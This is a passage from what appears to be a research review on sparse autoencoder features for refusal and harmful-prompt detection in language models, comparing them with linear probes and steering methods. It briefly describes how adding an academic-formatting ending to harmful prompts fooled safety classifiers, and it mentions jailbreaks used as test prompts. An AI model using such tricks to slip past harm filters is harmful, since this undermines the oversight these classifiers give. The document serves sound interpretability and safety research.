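It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

An example with invented similarities shows how this can happen. When one feature, with the best possible weight, approximates the refusal direction, the relative error is one minus the square of their cosine similarity. A single feature with a similarity of 0.8 therefore leaves an error of 0.36. Thirty-two features at right angles to one another, each with a similarity of only 0.14, together leave an error of 1 − 32 × 0.14² ≈ 0.37. The Pile dictionary contains much of the refusal direction, but in small pieces spread across many features.

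The regression gave the Pile features the best available weights, which makes the result more convincing. But it took the features in a fixed order, and a search over the whole dictionary might have found a better set of 32.

#### What the top features respond to

The researchers then read the chat passages that most strongly activated each SAE's top three features, ranked the same way. A negative difference means the feature is more active on harmless instructions.

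| SAE | Difference in mean activation | Where the feature is most active |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | Chat-format tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | The same, often for requests with sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | Chat-format tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| Pile | 1.18 | Chat-format tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and some chat-format tokens, often in text about chemistry |
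| Pile | −0.84 | Chat-format tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The chat SAE's features make the refusal direction easy to interpret, since features for harmful requests push it one way and a feature for harmless requests pushes it the other. Two of the three Pile features have no obvious connection with refusal. The researchers say their interpretation of the features is shallow and may be wrong.

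The Pile SAE did have a feature related to harm, and its direction was the closest to the refusal direction. It was often active on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", anywhere in the prompt. The researchers describe it as a feature for mentions of harm, and the chat SAE's best feature as one for the end of a harmful request. They think the two differ because text about harmful things is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so a feature dedicated to such instructions would be a poor use of one of the SAE's only 32,768 features.

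Yeo and colleagues later drew a similar distinction, in other models, between harm features and refusal features. On that reading, an SAE can learn harm features from almost any broad collection of text but may need chat data to learn a good refusal feature.

The chat SAE's best feature was also more similar to the refusal direction than any Pile SAE feature was. In a steering test, it changed refusals more than the Pile SAE's best feature did and slightly more than the refusal direction itself, which suggests that the model uses what the feature represents.

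### Chat text or chat model

The chat SAE might have learned its refusal feature from the refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M's replies. To check, the researchers trained another SAE on only the users' messages, a total of 100 million tokens. This SAE still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on four times as much text, and it also did better in many of the other comparisons. The requests seem to matter more than the refusals, at least for a direction measured before the reply begins. Features for what happens during a reply may still depend on training on replies, and the researchers suggest using replies written by the studied model itself.

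The researchers also asked whether the training text mattered more than the choice of language model. They trained two more SAEs on the activations of the Qwen 1.5 0.5B base model, one with the Pile and one with LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the same tokens, settings and chat format as before. That gave them all four combinations of model and text. They tested every SAE on the same refusal direction, taken from the chat model.

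The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. It also contained a single feature closer to that direction than any feature in the other SAE. So an SAE can learn a useful feature for refusal from a model without chat training, provided the text contains the right situations. Chat training may attach refusal to a distinction between kinds of request that the base model already makes.

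The two base-model SAEs scored almost the same on the standard measures. When each was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, they explained 80% and 79% of the variance, and both kept 98% of the model's predictive ability. Again, a researcher could not have told from these figures which SAE was better for studying refusal.

The researchers had hoped that one good SAE would work for every purpose, but they now think this is much less likely. They suggest either training very large SAEs on varied text or fine-tuning an existing SAE on the text of interest.

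They published the work as an interim report and acknowledged its limits. It covers one very small chat model. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, without trying other random seeds or sparsity settings, so some of the gap could be due to chance. All the SAEs used the older ReLU design, and the results might differ for top-k or JumpReLU. A larger dictionary might also have contained the missing feature. The problem may not be limited to Qwen, because one of the four had earlier noticed that the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B was spread over many features of a Gemma Scope SAE, also trained on pretraining text. But nobody had a chat-trained SAE for that model to compare it with.

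#### Would more text from the same source help?

The Pile SAE might have learned a better refusal feature from more of the Pile. Koriagin and colleagues provide some evidence on this, although they studied storage rather than safety. They trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B for a fixed number of steps while varying the number of distinct activations, so smaller sets were repeated more often. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features and a budget of at least 640 million tokens, explained variance stopped improving noticeably somewhere between 40 and 80 million distinct activations. Results for mathematical text and Python code levelled off in a similar range.

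If the same holds for Qwen 1.5, training on more than 400 million tokens of the Pile would have added little to explained variance. It might still have improved the features for refusal, because explained variance mostly reflects common concepts and can level off while an SAE is still improving on rare ones. But more text from the same source would not make rare concepts more frequent, so they would remain at a disadvantage in a dictionary of fixed size.

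### Evidence from larger models

McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tried several kinds of training text while building a chat interface that let users adjust the model's features. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M produced the most effective features. Training on FineWeb, or on activations from a model without chat training, also produced interesting features, but these did not transfer as well to chat.

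They suspect that many features that influence a chat model's behaviour are active on the chat format's special tokens, for example to indicate the style of answer the model should give, and that an SAE trained on other text misses these features. In the Qwen experiment, the Pile SAE had the special tokens in its training text and still lacked a clean refusal feature, which suggests that the content of the conversations matters too.

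Mixing chat with web text did not work as well as McGrath and colleagues had hoped. The mixtures produced a wider range of features, many of them easy to interpret, but also far more dead and rarely active ones, and the features seemed much less suitable for steering. The researchers suspect that features become interpretable earlier in training than they become useful for steering. With a fixed amount of text, greater variety leaves fewer examples for each feature, so many may become interpretable but never useful for steering. If so, adding a little chat to a web mixture might produce a refusal feature that looks right but steers poorly. These are impressions from developing a product, and the article gives no measurements for them.

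A comparison from 2025 extends the argument from refusal to misaligned personas. Researchers studying emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained four SAEs on one layer with different mixtures of text. In an initial analysis, training on chat produced substantially more features related to misalignment than training on pretraining text. Wang and colleagues, however, found a toxic persona feature in GPT-4o using pretraining text alone. Their dictionary was about 16 times as large, which by the frequency argument would leave room for rarer concepts. The researchers who compared the four SAEs also looked for features at the last token before the reply, a part of the prompt that exists only in chats, which may have favoured the chat-trained SAEs.

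### Refusal features from web text

SAEs trained on web pages can contain usable refusal features, which suggests that the training text does not strictly decide which features exist. He and colleagues found their Qwen3 refusal features in SAEs trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Steering the 4-billion-parameter model caused a great deal of over-refusal, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better on XSTest, where refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.5% to 76% and refusals of safe ones from 4.4% to 9.6%. On WildGuard, the same feature raised refusals by about 14 points for both unsafe and safe prompts. The researchers suspect that their features capture a kind of refusal that transfers unevenly.

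Part of the difference from the Qwen 1.5 result may come from which part of the text each study examined, though nobody has tested this explanation. He and colleagues chose features that were active on the words of a refusal, such as an apology followed by a statement that the assistant cannot help. People also apologise and decline things on web pages, so an SAE could learn a feature for such language without training on chats. The Qwen 1.5 study looked at the end of the request, before any refusal began, and harmful requests to an assistant are much rarer on the web. A feature for the language of declining could well make a model refuse while being poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would fit the WildGuard results.

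Yeo and colleagues also controlled refusal with SAEs that were not trained on a chat model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B they needed a causal search to find the right features, roughly as one would expect if the dictionary had divided refusal among many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, similarity to the refusal direction was enough to find them, even though *Llama Scope* (2024) trained those SAEs on SlimPajama, a general text collection drawn largely from the web.

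The claim that training text decides which features exist is therefore too strong. Web text can produce features that control refusal, and in some models they are easy to find. The Qwen 1.5 experiment supports a narrower claim, that the text affects how many features together represent refusal and how closely the best one matches it. That still matters to someone who wants to steer by clamping a single feature. He and colleagues did not train a second SAE on chats, so their result does not show how much better a chat-trained feature would have been.

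### The training text of public dictionaries

Most researchers who steer refusal use an SAE that somebody else trained, because training one is expensive. They therefore also rely on somebody else's choice of training text.

| Language models | Text used to train the SAEs |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Google's proprietary text |
| Gemma 3, base versions | Text like that used to pretrain Gemma 3 |
| Gemma 3, chat versions | The same text, followed by Gemma's replies to prompts from two chat datasets |
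| Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama |
| Six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 base models and one chat model | The Qwen team's own pretraining data |
| Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | FineWeb-Edu |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | LMSYS-Chat-1M |

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) come closest to what the Qwen 1.5 researchers recommended. For each Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, they first trained SAEs on the base version with pretraining text. They then trained copies of these SAEs further on the chat version, using prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations, and replies written by the corresponding Gemma model. Starting from an existing SAE speeds up training and makes it easier to compare the chat SAE's features with those of the base SAE.

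McDougall and colleagues evaluated the SAEs on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data unless they note otherwise, so the published quality scores are little evidence of how well the chat versions represent refusal. The release includes SAEs from before and after the chat stage for models of five sizes, which would allow a much larger version of the Qwen 1.5 test. That test would still have to account for the language model changing between the two stages along with the text.

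*Qwen-Scope*, by contrast, trains all its SAEs on pretraining data, and all but those for Qwen3.5-27B use base models. By the frequency argument, these SAEs should represent toxic content better than an assistant's decision to refuse. That fits the uses the Qwen team reports, which include classifying toxic text but not steering refusal. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because the team does not describe its pretraining data, which may well include conversations.

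Goodfire, the company where McGrath and colleagues did their work, trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on LMSYS-Chat-1M. That dataset includes a good deal of harmful material, and the SAEs learned features for it, most of them related to graphic descriptions of crime. Goodfire removed these features before releasing the dictionaries. Together with dead features, they made up about 30% of the dictionary for the 8B model and 3.5% of the one for the 70B model. A researcher who finds no harm feature in these dictionaries therefore cannot conclude that the SAE failed to learn one.

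Some groups now choose training text to cover harmful content from the start. The SAEs in *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, released with a paper on when language models are vulnerable, were trained on equal parts of SlimPajama and BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers for safety research. The target model wrote new answers to the BeaverTails prompts, and each training batch contained equal numbers of activations from the base and chat versions of the model. Each SAE has 65,536 features and was trained on 500 million tokens. Safety data makes up half of this mixture, compared with less than 4% of the examples in O'Brien and colleagues' mixture.

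## The case for linear probes and dense directions instead

Researchers usually need labelled prompts to choose a refusal feature, and they can use the same prompts to train a linear probe or compute a difference of means. Neither method requires them to have an SAE or decide what text to train one on. Advocates of these simpler methods argue that they work at least as well as SAEs wherever labels exist, so researchers need a good reason to do the extra work an SAE requires.

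Training an SAE can take a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs for about a week on one chip, whereas Arditi and colleagues needed only 256 prompts to compute a refusal direction. *AxBench*, which compares ways of detecting concepts and steering with them, generated 144 training examples per concept for less than a cent. But one SAE training run produces thousands of features, and anyone who downloads a public SAE can skip the training.

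For detection, the two approaches differ in what they take as input. A linear probe estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful from the activation *x*, and an SAE probe estimates it from the strengths of a small set *S* of features:

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad p_{\text{SAE}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in S} v_j z_j + b\Big),$$

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The SAE computes every $z_j$ from *x*, so it cannot add information, and it loses whatever its dictionary fails to represent. It could still help by offering better building blocks. If a few features match the concepts that make a request harmful, a probe limited to those features has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in its training prompts, and it might cope better with unfamiliar ones.

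Most of the studies measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons prompts

The most favourable early results for features came from Anthropic in October 2024. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on raw activations. Both kinds had to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The activations came from an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The training prompts were synthetic, and there were several test sets, one written by humans.

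The feature classifiers did best when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. With this method, they matched or slightly beat the raw-activation classifiers on the synthetic test sets. Raw activations were slightly better on the human set in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features had their clearest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They scored 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

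Oversampling synthetic biology text in the SAE's training data improved the feature classifiers on every test set except the one with human prompts. That exception weakens the result, because human prompts are the closest to what a deployed filter would receive. Part of the gain may come from the SAE's synthetic training text resembling the synthetic test prompts.

The features also exposed a flaw in the data. One feature, active on instructions for formatting academic papers, counted as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. Bricken and colleagues wrote three endings that activated it, such as a request for an abstract of at most 150 words, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both kinds of classifier then rated almost all 900 prompts harmless. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same shortcut, but it was harder to find using raw activations. When the researchers searched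 for weaknesses that way, they found phrases of thanks, which fooled the classifiers far less often.

So features helped with auditing even where they did not improve accuracy. Bricken and colleagues present the work as preliminary and consider raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

### DeepMind's test on unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more demanding test of whether SAE probes could recognise harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. They labelled harmful requests as harmful even when a jailbreak succeeded, so the probes had to detect harm rather than refusal. They also placed harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not rely on alarming vocabulary.

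| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark for over-refusal and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including two role-play prompts and an optimised string of tokens | Two others |
| Harmless tasks using the text | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
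| Number of prompts | 4,046 | 3,850 |

A linear probe on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, SAE probes handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected them to do better.

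They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, so a probe could use every feature at once. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore held information the probe needed to generalise.

#### SAEs trained on chats

Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAE's training text was the reason it did worse than the linear probe. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without any replies from the model. The researchers trained new SAEs entirely on chats and fine-tuned existing ones on chats. Both helped about equally, but the fine-tuned SAEs closed only about half the gap. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference.

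Fine-tuning on chats reduced the loss from using reconstructions much less, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning seems to have helped mainly by concentrating harmful intent in fewer features, while recovering little of the information the SAE discards. This fits the Qwen 1.5 experiment, where chat text made the refusal direction easier to express with a few features. It also shows a limit to what better training text can do for detection. Smith and colleagues recommend fine-tuning an ordinary SAE on some chat text, as McDougall and colleagues later did for Gemma Scope 2.

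#### How much the result counts against SAEs

The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have tied with it. The linear probe had also benefited from the SAE. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best SAE features for separating the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. A linear probe trained on the original data might have relied on them and generalised less well.

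Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tests a different hypothesis, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts.

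Nanda's reply matters more to someone building a filter, since the filter has to work whatever the reason for the gap. The DeepMind result counts less against sparse autoencoders when the goal is to study why a model refuses, because Yeo and colleagues found that their refusal features predicted the model's own refusals better than a linear probe did.

### When SAE probes beat the baselines

The result for harmful intent might be specific to that task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets on subjects from grammar to the sports that athletes play. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

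They simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved performance. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly.

The researchers then made the conditions harder, since a good set of concepts should help most when the labels provide little information. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and, in a direct comparison with logistic regression, corrupted up to half the labels. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but they did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions.

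SAE probes also tended to generalise worse on eight datasets with altered test prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Anthropic's features had done better than raw activations on translated prompts, so whether an SAE helps across languages seems to depend on the concept and the dictionary.

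Kantamneni and colleagues offer an explanation for part of Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic's feature classifiers used each feature's highest activation in the prompt, and the corresponding baseline used the highest value of each raw coordinate. A single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value is not very informative. A fairer baseline learns which tokens to attend to:

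$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}.$$

Training sets both vectors: *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* determines what the probe reads from it.

| Comparison | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|
| Both probes read only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe reads the whole prompt, baseline reads the last token | 19.6% |
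| Either probe can read the whole prompt | 8.7% |

More than half of the SAE probes' apparent gain from reading the whole prompt disappeared once the baseline could read it too. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE probes beat baselines on safety datasets, but the same concern applies there because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, those baselines read only one token.

The most interesting success was on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where the combined vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, probably because one feature has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes. Harm datasets also contain disputed labels, so this could matter for safety, but the study didn't test it on them.

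### Steering on AxBench

A direction that detects a concept well need not be good for steering. AxBench tests both uses for 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts come from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it. For steering, a language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (*c*), how relevant it is to the instruction (*r*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

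$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent, relevant reply that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, and one that includes it awkwardly, with ratings of 1, 2 and 2, scores 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
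| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The detection result reflects how the feature was chosen more than how well SAEs work. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the dense methods. The test was also easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

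On steering, the difference of means did better than the SAE features, but it scored only 0.239 out of 2. It won only 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons with the SAE, counting ties as half. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE features, perhaps because later layers make little use of its direction. AxBench therefore supports prompting and fine-tuning much more strongly than dense directions.

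It also tests whether a model can work a topic into its answers, which is quite different from declining a request. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction and the best chat-trained feature in the Qwen 1.5 experiment both worked far better than one would expect from these scores.

### Better feature selection

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs scored too low on AxBench because the features used for steering only detect their concepts. They repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B using only features with high output scores, which measure whether amplifying a feature makes its associated words more likely.

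| Steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, from AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

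The filtered features beat the difference of means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at one. But much of the improvement came before filtering. At layer 31, repeating the test raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and filtering added another 0.083. Arad and colleagues suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge could explain the first increase. They did not rerun the other methods, whose scores might also have risen.

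The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts. Researchers can use filtering to identify a refusal feature that is unlikely to steer well, but filtering cannot provide a better one if the dictionary has none.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labels instead. It matched the features of Gemma Scope SAEs to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. For several sites, steering scores were close to AxBench's figure for LoRA but below prompting. This approach again favours concepts that the dictionary represents well. It also gives up one of the SAE's main advantages, which is that it doesn't need labels. Anyone with labelled examples of a concept could compute a dense direction from them.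 Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

The two approaches can also work together. Liu and colleagues found that features whose directions are close to a linear probe's tend to steer about as well as the top-ranked features. A researcher could therefore use a probe to find useful features that the usual ranking misses.

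### Finding concepts nobody specified

Most of these comparisons begin with a concept that the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the negative results, because many methods work well for detection, steering and unlearning once the concept is specified. They expect SAEs to be more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example when studying what makes some news headlines attract more clicks than others. A concept is "unknown" in this sense if the researcher could not have named it in advance, even if it turns out to be familiar.

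Several safety results fit this description. Wang and colleagues found a toxic persona in GPT-4o that they had not named in advance. Bricken and colleagues did not know that academic formatting would make harmful prompts look harmless, and Smith and colleagues noticed the missing question marks only because a feature responded to them.

Linear probes can sometimes reveal dataset flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that AI-written text in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human text often ended with a space. They then ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile. It was most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. However, a probe gives only one direction to inspect, while an SAE can separate several patterns that contribute to the same classification.

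Peng and colleagues' distinction narrows the case for using SAEs to control refusal, because refusal is a known concept with many labelled examples. An SAE might still reveal what triggers refusal, as it did when Lee and colleagues traced refusals back to features for scams and infectious disease. A developer could then compute a dense direction for any trigger worth controlling.

### Treating harm as an anomaly

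Labels may also be missing because a kind of harm is new. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE only on safe prompts and flags prompts that look unusual by comparison. This is the opposite of adding harmful text to the training data so that the SAE learns features for it.

Their method relies on similar prompts activating mostly the same features. It sorts the safe prompts into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often, 1–2% of the dictionary. A new prompt's score is its distance from the centre μ of the nearest cluster, measured on the set *M* of features it kept:

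$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j(x) - \mu_j|.$$

As an invented example, suppose a prompt about cooking has strengths of 3, 2 and 0 on three retained features, and its cluster averages 2, 2 and 1. Its score is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A prompt in the same cluster with strengths of 9, 0 and 6 would score 7 + 2 + 5 = 14, and a threshold of 10 would flag it.

A second version adjusts the SAE slightly for each cluster and flags prompts that the adjusted SAE reconstructs badly. The table compares the better of the two versions with Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a point is. Mahalanobis distance does not select a sparse subset of features.

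| AUROC | Linear probe with harm labels | Better SAE version, safe data only | Mahalanobis distance, safe data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 0.756 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.919 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 0.901 |

Unlike a linear probe, the SAE method works without any examples of harm. But it performs much worse than the probe on all six models, and on two of them it is almost tied with the simpler anomaly measure. As a practical compromise that does require some labels, Chen and colleagues calibrate the scores with a small set of labelled unsafe data, about 1% of the total, and report near-optimal results.

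An anomaly detector can also mistake an unfamiliar subject for a dangerous one, so the safe prompts would need to cover nearly everything that ordinary users ask. The method is most useful as a supplement to a probe, for kinds of harm missing from the probe's training data. DeepMind's probe handled two new jailbreaks easily, but that is little evidence that it would detect entirely new categories of harm.

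### Where the laboratories stand

After their study, Smith and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of several negative results in detection, steering and unlearning. They did not rule out returning to it, and still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda favours judging interpretability work by measurable tasks that stand in for important safety problems and can be tested on current models.

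Goodfire has kept working with SAEs and published a practical guide to them in September 2026, but a month later its researcher Nick Cammarata questioned one of the main reasons for using them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that superposition does not explain why individual neurons in early models looked so confusing, and that most neurons in large language models are already understandable. He preliminarily estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. If that holds for refusal, researchers might be able to use a model's own neurons instead of training a dictionary. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but that some of the reaction to it is overblown.

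Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when researchers in its fellows programme described a new variant called turn-averaged SAEs. They call SAEs a valuable tool, although Anthropic presents the update's results as preliminary.

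## Does the difference come from the training text, or from size, random seed and model?

It is still unclear why some SAEs contain a good refusal feature and others do not. SAEs trained on different text usually also differ in size and language model, because separate groups trained them. Even an experiment that changes only the text has to allow for chance, since every SAE starts from random weights. Any of these factors could explain a missing feature, but they lead to different predictions.

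| Main cause | What one would then expect |
|---|---|
| Training text | SAEs trained on the same text resemble each other more than they resemble SAEs trained on other text |
| Random seed | SAEs trained on the same text differ about as much as SAEs trained on different text |
| Dictionary size | A wide enough dictionary trained on web text contains the missing refusal feature |
| Language model | SAEs trained on a base model lack a good refusal feature even if their training text includes chats |

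### Random seed

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights. The loss has many local minima, so two training runs on identical data can end with different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

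The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so the comparison needs a way to pair them. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right).$$

They paired the features twice, once using the directions $d_i$ that the features write to and once using the encoder's directions $w_i$. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

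Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature matched to it in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. A web-text SAE without a refusal feature might therefore have had one with a different seed.

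A comparison of two datasets needs at least two seeds per dataset to rule this out. Let $S_{AA}$ be the share of features that match between two SAEs trained on text A, $S_{BB}$ the same for text B, and $S_{AB}$ the share that match between an SAE trained on A and one trained on B. The effect of the text is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{AA} + S_{BB}\right) - S_{AB}.$$

Suppose two SAEs trained on the same text share 42% of their features. If SAEs trained on different text share 40%, the text accounts for 2 percentage points of the mismatch, and if they share 15%, it accounts for 27 points. A study with one SAE per dataset measures only $S_{AB}$, the overlap between SAEs trained on different text, so it cannot show how much of the mismatch would have occurred even with the same text.

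Chance matters even more for a single feature. Suppose an SAE has a 50% chance of learning a clean refusal feature whatever text it is trained on. With one chat SAE and one web SAE, there is a 25% chance that only the chat SAE learns the feature, which would look like an effect of the dataset. With five seeds per dataset, the chance that all five chat SAEs and none of the web SAEs learn it is about one in a thousand.

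#### Which features change with the seed

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting weights. They then checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

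The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more to word fragments and punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the model's predictions, so a feature that strongly affects refusal might be stable. But harmful requests to an assistant are rare in web text, and rarely active features tend to be less stable, so the result does not settle whether refusal features are stable.

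Unstable features from different seeds also span largely the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but a given feature in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane equally well.

If refusal lies in such a region, one seed could produce a feature that closely matches the refusal direction while another spreads that direction over several features. The Qwen 1.5 researchers found this difference between their chat and Pile SAEs and attributed it to the training text.

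Their ReLU design makes this explanation less likely, because both seed studies found ReLU SAEs more stable than top-k SAEs. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the ReLU SAEs' features were unstable. Three SAEs trained on chat text also represented refusal better than the Pile SAE, but the Pile SAE would rank last of the four a quarter of the time by chance alone. The training text is still the better explanation for a gap that large, though a few more seeds would make the case much stronger.

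Longer training does not remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Pooling features from several runs and initializing a new SAE with the ones that recurred most often worked better, and the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Someone looking for a refusal feature could similarly trust only candidates that reappear with other seeds.

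Comparisons between public SAEs may overstate how stable their features are. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so similarities between them may partly come from that seed.

#### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to redesign SAEs so that the seed would matter less. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data from the same source, end with almost the same directions and almost the same activation strengths:

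$$\|D - D'\,\Pi^{\top}\| \le \varepsilon_D, \qquad \|z(x) - \Pi\, z'(x)\| \le \varepsilon_z.$$

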